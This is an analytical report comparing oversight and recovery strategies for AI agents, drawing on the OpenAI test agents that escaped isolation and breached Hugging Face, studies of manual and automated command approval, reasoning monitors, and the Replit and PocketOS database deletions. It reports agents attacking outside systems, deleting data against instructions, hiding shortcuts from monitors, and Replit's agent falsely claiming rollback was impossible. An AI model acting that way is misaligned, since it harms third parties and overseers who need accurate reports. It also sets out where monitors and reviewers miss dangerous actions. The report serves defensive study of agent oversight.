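The damage was limited partly because the agents had a narrow goal. A destructive attacker could have done much more harm with the same credentials, for example by deleting data. Hugging Face showed that it could recover from intruders who mostly read and copied data, but the incident did not test whether it could restore its customers' models after a mass deletion.

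Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. This resembles Perrow's principle that organisations should pay for the accidents they cause, except that Hugging Face, the victim, had to request the help.

### The control reading

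Advocates of control can point out that OpenAI placed fewer safeguards on agents in a hacking test than on the agents its ordinary customers use. Some of this was deliberate, because measuring how well a model can hack requires switching off the filters that stop it from hacking.

But OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning and still measured their hacking ability, because reading an agent's reasoning without penalising it should not make the agent any worse at hacking. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

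OpenAI has since estimated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would mean no later than the early hours of 10 July. A day would have been more than enough time to respond if staff had acted as quickly as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert.

The company made this estimate after its investigators had studied the incident and used what they learned to make their monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour, so it may be too favourable. The estimate also leaves out how many false alarms the same monitors would raise in other hacking tests. It covers only whether an alert would have gone out, and the test continued after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI now has stricter rules about when staff must pause a test. Without them,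 the test might have continued even after an earlier warning.

OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the standard ChatGPT setup. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained. The attack would have been much slower, but the break-in might still have happened, because one agent's discovery was enough to let others in.

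Leveson would probably start earlier, with the design of the test. OpenAI gave highly persistent agents very large amounts of computing time and tasks that may have been impossible. It found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. It is now training models to say when a task is broken and to stop safely, which addresses one reason for the behaviour rather than relying on catching it afterwards.

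### The resilience reading

For advocates of resilience, the main lesson is that the isolation failed even though OpenAI had tested it, because the agents got out through flaws that neither the company nor its supplier knew about. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that security engineers have long assumed such environments will fail, and so they add monitoring and limit how far an intruder can get. OpenAI instead let every agent reach one shared service with internet access. Horatau therefore sees the incident more as a failure of ordinary security operations than as a surprising feat of AI.

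This argument counts against spending the whole budget on one strong barrier. Once the agents had found a way past OpenAI's barrier, the company took more than a week to notice that they were on the internet again. The argument does not clearly favour resilience over control, however, because Leveson would also have objected to the shared service.

Hugging Face's response is better evidence for resilience. The company had no say in how OpenAI ran the test and no power to restrict or switch off the models. Once the agents were inside, its only protection was its own monitoring and repairs, which worked without OpenAI's help. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun investigating before the two companies made contact.

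Even so, better control at Hugging Face would have made the recovery easier. The company lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among the weaknesses the agents used, and says a capable human attacker could have found them too. One account had administrator rights over several internal systems because it had been set up incorrectly. Correcting that mistake beforehand would presumably have taken far less work than rebuilding a third of the infrastructure.

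OpenAI's response of 5 July is harder for advocates of resilience to explain. The company restored the service in hours and resumed its tests in two days. That would look excellent on most measures of recovery, but the quick restart also gave the agents another chance. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company had first seen the incident as a security problem and only later understood that the models had turned to harmful strategies to solve hard tasks.

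Some of this evidence comes only from the two companies. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings and let in outside investigators on a small scale. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and studied what the agents did, not how managers made decisions. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That is strong language, but the decision an organisation would most want to learn from, that of 27 June, remains unexplained.

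A single incident also cannot show how often such things happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* names Meta, along with Anthropic, as a developer whose models have hacked real systems during testing, so this was not a one-off. But estimating a rate would require knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble and how many had trouble that nobody noticed. The conditions were also unusual, because persistent models with reduced safeguards were taking a test that rewarded hacking. A company that uses an agent to tidy customer records should not expect the agent to attack a stranger's servers, but the company could easily repeat OpenAI's hasty restart.

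## Can people or automated monitors intervene in time?

OpenAI's staff received a warning two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the test continue, so a working alarm does not guarantee that anyone will act. To intervene in time, a person or program has to notice a harmful action, decide what to do and stop it before the effects become permanent. The case for control depends on this happening often enough to matter. If it rarely happens, a company should spend more of its money on limiting what agents can reach and repairing what they damage.

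### Three forms of oversight

People or automated monitors can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

| Form of oversight | Time | Attention | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent waits for an answer, but every request delays the work | Short bursts, perhaps hundreds of times a day | What this command will do, and whether the user wanted it |
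| Watching and interrupting | Seconds or minutes | Continuous, although almost nothing happens | What normal behaviour looks like, what the agent is doing now and how to stop it safely |
| Reviewing afterwards | Hours or days, if people can still undo the effects | A long, concentrated effort | What the task required, including anything the agent left out |

A clerk who approves merges in the customer database can take as long as needed on each one, but the queue keeps growing. A technician watching the agent has much less time. Someone who checks a sample the next morning can work slowly, but can help affected customers only if the company still has their records.

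Besides the authority and access that Jenkins and colleagues call for, overseers need time, training and expertise, according to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026).

### Anthropic's test of manual approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so the figure alone is weak evidence of how people respond to the rare dangerous one, which is what matters here.

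Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

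The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
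| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software reviewer alone let 116 dangerous commands through, or 11%. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have reduced that only to 110, because the testers caught just six of the commands the software missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the software's, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to recognise.

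People also became less careful as a session went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. A clerk who approves merges all day would handle most of them after the first 50 requests, when the testers' refusal rate had already dropped.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. It published these results to explain why the automated reviewer was about to become the default for many subscribers. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where approving a bad command had no consequences for them, so an engineer with access to live customer records might do better. But the practice environment is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because it was the same throughout.

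Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### Why people stop reading

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, also found that people approve requests without reading them closely. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did for six of seven types of action. The survey relies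 on self-reports, but it casts doubt on the idea that high stakes are enough to keep developers alert.

Fatigue is part of the explanation. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Any tool that learns what to allow from past approvals may therefore treat a tired user's habit as a preference.

Approval requests are often uninformative. A user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run, but the request does not show what the code will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had told the agent to stop asking, and in 31 the request did not give them enough information to decide. Some reports involved both.

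### What the automated reviewer misses

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes its own mistakes. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage version. A quick filter stopped anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check then released most of the false alarms, so the two stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. But the slower check also released some dangerous actions, raising the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

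The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The company's agent had a similarly vague instruction to merge obvious duplicates, which a reviewer might take as permission to delete the married couples' accounts.

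Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither figure predicts the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Even a small miss rate matters when agents issue many commands. Suppose the company's thirty agents each issue 1,000 commands a day, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer that misses 11% of the dangerous commands would let through about three a day, or roughly 100 a month. If people caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would let through about 26 a day. If the reviewer also blocked 0.4% of harmless commands, it would produce about 120 false alarms a day, and roughly four in five of its blocks would be mistakes.

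Most false alarms cause little disruption, because Claude usually tries another way of doing the task. But when a block is correct, its next attempt may also be dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has to judge an unusual sequence of actions after perhaps an hour of paying no attention.

Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is sensible only if the reviewers are far more careful than the testers were.

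### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators had to watch for trouble. Operators were often seen by designers as unreliable, yet they were left with the tasks that designers could not automate. Automation therefore took away the easy parts of the job, along with the practice operators needed for the difficult parts.

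Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Taking over from a machine is also difficult. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on minimal information. If the night technician spent 20 minutes catching up while the agent kept running, another 1,200 accounts would disappear.

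Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown whenever it is simple and cheap. Pausing the agent in the customer database case is both, so the agent should pause itself after an unusual run of deletions and let the technician investigate. For failures that unfold in seconds, she says a reliable automatic response is essential. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Advocates of control and those who want to delegate less could both accept that rule.

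She also raises a deeper objection to human monitoring. Organisations install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions, which she calls "an impossible task". The objection is weaker for AI agents, because they still fail at some things that most people find easy, as Kelly and colleagues showed. A clerk who looks properly can see at once that Mary Smith and John Smith are different people. But no clerk can check 10,000 merges quickly enough to keep up with the agent, so Bainbridge's conclusion still holds at that scale.

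She recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### What flight crews could still do

Aviation provides evidence about people with far more training than the average office worker. *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (Rayo and colleagues, 2025), which Woods draws on, re-analysed 18 incidents and accidents. It traced how mismatches arose between the crew, the automation and the actual situation, and how crews dealt with them.

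Automation often made the problem harder to diagnose. One system could hide another's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Bainbridge had warned of this, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. When automatic protections missed a fault, they delayed the crew's diagnosis, and their false alarms could prompt the wrong action. Too many alerts at once could cause the crew to miss the important one.

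Crews sometimes could not tell which system had authority over which function, or did not notice when this changed. Control could return to them in "bumpy, large, and late" transfers. Automated systems could also counteract the crew's attempts to recover, much as the merging agent could undo a technician's repairs.

Yet crews played a central part in resolving the failures, mainly by changing which automated systems were running and what each one controlled. To do this, they needed to recognise that the current arrangement was wrong and have a way to change it, but they did not need to outperform the automation at its own task. This favours giving the technician a simple switch for each agent over asking the technician to check every merge.

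The re-analysis covers only incidents and accidents, so it cannot show how often crews succeed. Airline crews also have emergency training and a colleague beside them, while a technician working alone at two in the morning has neither.

### Reviewing finished work

People who review an agent's work afterwards don't have to keep pace with it, but they can still miss errors while feeling sure they have checked. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions.

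Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A manager therefore cannot identify a bad review by asking how confident the reviewer is.

Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants had caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. The company should therefore choose reviewers who know customer records well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

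A visible failure made people more careful, but possibly not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. These samples are small, but the results suggest that a company should not expect one alarming incident to keep its reviewers alert for months.

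### When monitors read the reasoning

Software can also monitor the reasoning a model writes while it works, which might reveal an intention to cheat before the model acts on it. But this depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and training can make the written reasoning match the model's actions less closely.

Google reported in October 2026 that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to monitors. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts before this training and mentioned 90, then took 80 afterwards and mentioned 30. A monitor that searches the reasoning would find two-thirds fewer shortcuts, although the actual number fell by only a fifth.

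Reading the reasoning would still be worthwhile in this example, because it reveals 30 shortcuts. But a monitor can get worse without being changed if the company that supplies the agent trains the model differently.

Anthropic's automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. This partly protects it, because the agent cannot argue for approval. According to Anthropic, the reviewer can also catch a model that hides its reasoning, as long as the action itself breaks a rule. A monitor that reads the reasoning may catch a model whose individual actions look harmless. The two have different weaknesses, so a company has good reason to use both.

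### Oversight as an excuse

Poor oversight may be worse than no oversight if it persuades an organisation to use a system it would otherwise have rejected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to check automated decisions. He found that most of the evidence contradicted their assumption that people could do this reliably. In one study, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

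Green thinks such rules create a false sense of security. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green replies that a tool that never changes a decision has no purpose, and one that does still has the faults that worried the court.

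He also argues that these rules shift the blame. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible. Managers at the database company could likewise blame the clerk for every bad merge the clerk signed, even though they had set a pace that made careful review impossible.

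Green wants a public body to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. He does not conclude that organisations should remove people and let algorithms decide. His demand for evidence could also apply to the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act.

Green's evidence mostly concerns people who combine a prediction with their own judgement, as a judge does with a risk score. Approving an agent's command is a different task, though Anthropic's results suggest that people are no better at it. Green also mentions an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and it is worth finding out why they succeeded.

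### The control side's reply

Advocates of control can answer that this evidence counts only against badly designed oversight, such as asking people to review hundreds of unreadable requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a version of this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills overseers need, but blame the way companies build and deploy agents. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and help people regain an understanding of what an agent is doing. They also want organisations that use agents to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and maintain their practical skills.

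Some evidence supports them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they want a different feature, but the rejections show that people engage with questions they can understand. The clerk might therefore do better with one question about the agent's rule for finding duplicates than with 10,000 questions about its results. Timing also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), 48 people finished tasks 13.54% faster when they checked an agent's work at well-chosen points instead of only at the end.

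Better information can also improve decisions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows an automated approver what changed. If the approver blocks the command, Caper discards the changes. On one test, commands led to harm in 6.7% of cases, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. When the harmful behaviour was hidden inside other programs, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. A similar preview could show a clerk which accounts would disappear, although the company cannot preview an email to a customer in the same way.

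These results make the reply plausible but do not prove it. *When Should Users Check?* measured speed and preference, and Caper's approver is a program, so neither shows that a tired person with a better screen will stop most dangerous actions. Green calls the possible improvement an open empirical question, but notes that training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines without eliminating it. Even if redesign works, it may do so by giving people fewer decisions, and automated monitors or fixed limits would then have to handle the rest.

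### Measurements that would decide the question

Much of the research cannot settle whether people or automated monitors can intervene in time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. A company can get better evidence by testing its own staff on their normal work.

The organisation could plant harmless imitations of dangerous merges among the real requests, and randomly show clerks either the current screen or one that lists the accounts about to disappear. It would need about 130 planted merges for each screen to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 14% and 28%. It should also record how many requests each clerk had handled before each planted merge, because a screen that helps only for the first hour would not solve the problem.

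The company should measure the time from the agent's first harmful action until the agent has actually stopped, including at night and at weekends, and compare it with the time before a deletion becomes permanent. The average can mislead. If half of all stops take two minutes and the other half take an hour, half will come too late when deletions become permanent after 40 minutes, even though the average is 31 minutes.

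Automated monitors need similar tests whenever the company changes the agent's model. The company should measure how many planted actions a monitor misses, how many false alarms it raises per shift and how many of its misses a person would catch. It should also plant tasks that tempt the agent to take a shortcut, and count how often the agent takes one without mentioning it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a similar test, the AgentMonBench benchmark, which measures whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user, and locate the evidence for them.

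If the better screen raised the clerks' catch rate to 90% late in a shift, and even the technicians' slowest stops still came before deletions became permanent, advocates of control would have good evidence that the problem was design. If clerks still missed most of the planted merges after several redesigns, the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, even if its procedures require it.

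## Can the harm be undone?

When neither a clerk nor a monitor stops the agent in time, the company has to undo what the agent did. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for relying on this. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check its code beforehand. An agent could therefore act first and have a person check afterwards, as long as that person can undo the action. When an action can't be undone, the user should limit the possible damage in advance by restricting what the agent can reach. For example, a user might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but still keep the agent away from the bank account.

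GoEX is software that carries out an agent's actions, and it can undo a database change in two ways. In reversal, a language model writes a second command meant to cancel the first. In versioning, the database keeps the change provisional until the user accepts it, and returns to its previous state if the user doesn't. Versioning is more dependable, because the model may write the wrong reversal command, but it slows the database down and can keep other users waiting.

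GoEX tests each undo command on a small mock database, which the model also writes. If the mock database gives both spouses in a couple the same phone number, a command that splits their merged account in two will pass the test and then give real customers the wrong number. Patil and colleagues describe a design but do not report how often its undo worked.

### Ways to put things back

A snapshot records the data at one moment, so restoring it loses every later change. Point-in-time recovery also keeps a log of later changes and replays them up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the bad merges began. An agent may also have changed files and settings, so DAPLab at Columbia University (2026) released two open-source systems that can restore a whole computing environment.

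These copies help only if they survive the accident, so the company needs at least one backup that the agent's login cannot reach. A log cannot replace that backup because, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, a record of a file cannot recreate it, even if the record includes a digital fingerprint of the file's contents. Zhu also calls for separate targets for how long recovery takes and how much recent data is lost. A company that restores a three-month-old backup in ten minutes recovers quickly but loses three months of data.

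A staged change takes effect only after someone reviews it, and restoring data can work this way. The hosting company Railway loads a backup beside the existing data and keeps the existing data when the customer switches to the backup. However, restoring a backup on Railway removes any newer backups, so a technician who picks the wrong date may lose a better copy.

A transaction groups several steps so that all of them take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this to an agent's whole task, which becomes final only if it passes set checks. If it fails, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them. *POLAR* (2026) describes a similar system called STRATUS, in which an undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and can reverse them if a severity measure gets worse. Neither system helps if its check uses the same mistaken rule about duplicates as the agent.

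Compensating actions deal with effects that have already occurred outside the system. If an agent charges a customer twice, the company can refund the money, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. SagaLLM, which *POLAR* also describes, works out compensating actions before a task starts and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would cost too much. By that definition, some actions are reversible for a company with plenty of staff but not for a small one.

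Organisations should usually revoke an agent's credentials before repairing the harm, because otherwise the agent can undo the repair. Revocation does not itself restore anything. Zhu proposes permissions that expire when a task ends and are cancelled immediately if the agent is halted. Organisations also need a rule for whether a command already running should finish.

### Agents rarely go back on their own

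An agent that makes a mistake could in principle restore the earlier state itself. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Recovery* with agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took tasks an agent had completed, pushed it off course partway through, and checked whether it could get back. Recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier state and repeating the remaining original actions produced the original result. The second condition matters because a hidden settings file may have changed even if the screen looks the same.

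The agents seldom restored the earlier state when left to carry on as usual. When a model was given the specific job of restoring it, its success rate rose more than tenfold. Poor recovery could also push a task further off course. These results favour a separate recovery procedure with a definite target over a general instruction to fix mistakes.

Restoring the agent is often not enough either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again, as the merging agent would with its rule about duplicates. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information or decision. An AI model classified the failures,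 and most of the runs came from question-answering tests, so the proportions may differ for agents that manage databases.

A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request, so that the recipient ignores a second copy. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent writes the request again and may word it differently, so the identifiers may not match. The company therefore needs a record of completed payments that restoring the agent does not erase.

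How often recovery is possible varies widely. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that 7.6% of failed runs were still recoverable for a coding agent, compared with 87.4% in a telecoms task, though the coding figure depended heavily on what counted as a repair. Evidence is also scarce because few works on always-on agents include any way to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026) counted only 27 out of 435.

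### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his production database. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version and a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) that the rollback worked after all. He reported the recovery on 18 July and dated the deletion to the day before, so restoring the data probably took about a day or less.

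The data was recoverable because Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, typically keeps up to seven days of changes. Replit had already documented that a rollback included database changes, according to The Stack. Lemkin had believed the agent, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right documentation. The missing safeguard was a separation between the development and live databases, which Replit began to introduce that weekend. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, according to Fortune (2025).

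PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, waited longer. The AI Incident Database dates its data loss to 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent hit a login problem while working in the company's test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups PocketOS could see disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

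More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway's Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got everything back. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Both Lemkin and Crane therefore had recoverable data that they believed they had lost. Because of this mistake, Crane's customers worked for days without records that still existed.

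The main safeguard missing at Railway was a delay. A customer who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. The agent also used an access token that Crane had created for managing web addresses. Crane did not know that the token could delete databases, and says Railway offered none with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

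Railway had already had a warning on 13 April, when a customer deleted the wrong volume in the same way (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, and nobody in the discussion mentioned the disaster backups. It is unclear whether those backups could have helped, but a customer cannot rely on a backup that the host's staff may not offer.

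Recovery also depends on how the agent did the damage. In May another business lost its data through a command run inside its database and asked Railway for the help PocketOS had received. The accepted answer to docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not commands that a customer runs inside the volume. The merging agent deletes accounts by running commands inside the database, so Railway's 48-hour delay would not protect those accounts.

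Some victims may not get their work back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work.

### A repair that made things worse

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, made its losses worse in August 2012 by reverting to an earlier version of its software. The system was ordinary automated trading software, not an AI agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes how a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code responded to a signal that had once started a disused program. On the eighth server, the signal still started that program, which kept sending orders because its count of completed trades no longer worked.

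While the system kept trading, staff looked for the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old program was still on those servers, so the signal now started it there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Going back to the previous version makes sense when the new version is at fault. Knight's technology staff had not yet found the fault, and they would have done better to disconnect the system from the market first, which required no diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do that. Hochstein predicts that repair agents will make some faults worse, as Knight's staff did, but faster.

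Rehearsing recovery can cause losses too. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster drill with test data, and one trading desk was still using it when the market opened on Monday. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. A company that uses test data in a drill should check that it has been removed before normal work resumes.

### When stopping faster beats preventing more

A simple formula helps a company decide whether to spend its next dollar on preventing incidents or on stopping them sooner:

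Yearly loss = incidents × (damage per minute × minutes to stop + cost of restoration + permanent harm)

Suppose the company's agents cause 10 incidents a year. Each does $2,000 of damage a minute for 30 minutes and then costs $20,000 to repair, for a total of $80,000. The company could halve the number of incidents or learn to stop each one in five minutes.

| | No permanent harm | $500,000 of permanent harm per incident |
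|---|---|---|
| No change | $800,000 | $5.8 million |
| Half as many incidents | $400,000 | $2.9 million |
| Each incident stopped in 5 minutes | $300,000 | $5.3 million |
| Both improvements | $150,000 | $2.65 million |

If the company can repair all the harm, stopping faster is the better choice. If each incident causes $500,000 of permanent harm, prevention is far better, because stopping faster still leaves ten incidents that each cause that harm. The two choices are equal when permanent harm averages $20,000 per incident, only a quarter of the $80,000 each incident already costs.

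An occasional failed restoration is enough to pass that point. If one restoration in ten fails and each failure costs $500,000, permanent harm averages $50,000 an incident. Halving the number of incidents would then bring the yearly loss to $650,000, while stopping them faster would bring it to $800,000.

In the calculation, permanent harm is the same however long an incident lasts. That is reasonable for a password file that leaves the company in the first second, but wrong for an agent that sends misleading letters to customers one after another. If the $500,000 builds up evenly over 30 minutes, stopping after five minutes reduces it to about $83,000, and the yearly loss falls to about $1.1 million. Stopping faster is then much better than halving the number of incidents. The company needs to estimate when harm becomes permanent as well as how large it is. It also has to subtract the cost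 of each improvement, which the table leaves out.

### Harm that restoration cannot reach

Disclosing personal data is the clearest example of irreversible harm for a company that holds it. Staff can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, but they cannot replace a customer's medical history or make a stranger forget it. The same is true of the private Hugging Face data that one of OpenAI's agents made public.

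Injury and death cannot be undone in a stricter sense, since money may help the victim or the family but does not reverse the harm. A hospital can correct a wrong dose in its records within seconds, but by then a patient may have received it. Lost time cannot be recovered either. PocketOS recovered its bookings, but its customers had already spent a Saturday working without them. Knight's trades gave some other investors worse prices, and repairing its own servers could not change that.

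*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines recovery as reaching a safe state in which harm is repaired "wherever possible", which allows for harm that cannot be undone. In its example, an agent updating software accidentally lets attackers add the computer to a botnet, a network of machines they control. Cleaning the computer would make it safe again but would not undo any attacks it had already taken part in.

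*Parallax* (2026) recommends that a person approve irreversible actions outside the organisation's own systems, such as sending emails or publishing messages. Requiring approval is sensible in principle, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A delay is often safer, because if the organisation holds the agent's emails for an hour, anyone who spots a mistake in that time can cancel them. Where a delay would not help, as with a drug dose the patient needs now, the organisation has to prevent the error or keep the agent away from the decision.

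### What would show that recovery works

A backup that opens without an error is weak evidence that the data has been restored correctly. The company could apply Bang and colleagues' stricter test by running the next day's ordinary work on both the restored database and an untouched copy, then comparing the results. This would reveal that a spouse's phone number was missing even if the account count was correct.

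The tests should cover different kinds of damage, including a deleted volume, harmful commands inside the database and errors that build up slowly. If the company keeps seven days of history, it cannot rewind a bad merge discovered on the eighth day. On a test system, staff should also try to delete the backups using the agent's own login. After each restoration, they should restart the agent and check that it does not repeat old payments or merges.

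The people on the night shift should run some of these tests without asking the agent what can be recovered. They should record how long the work took and how much recent data they lost, and count a test as failed if either figure exceeds a limit the company set beforehand.

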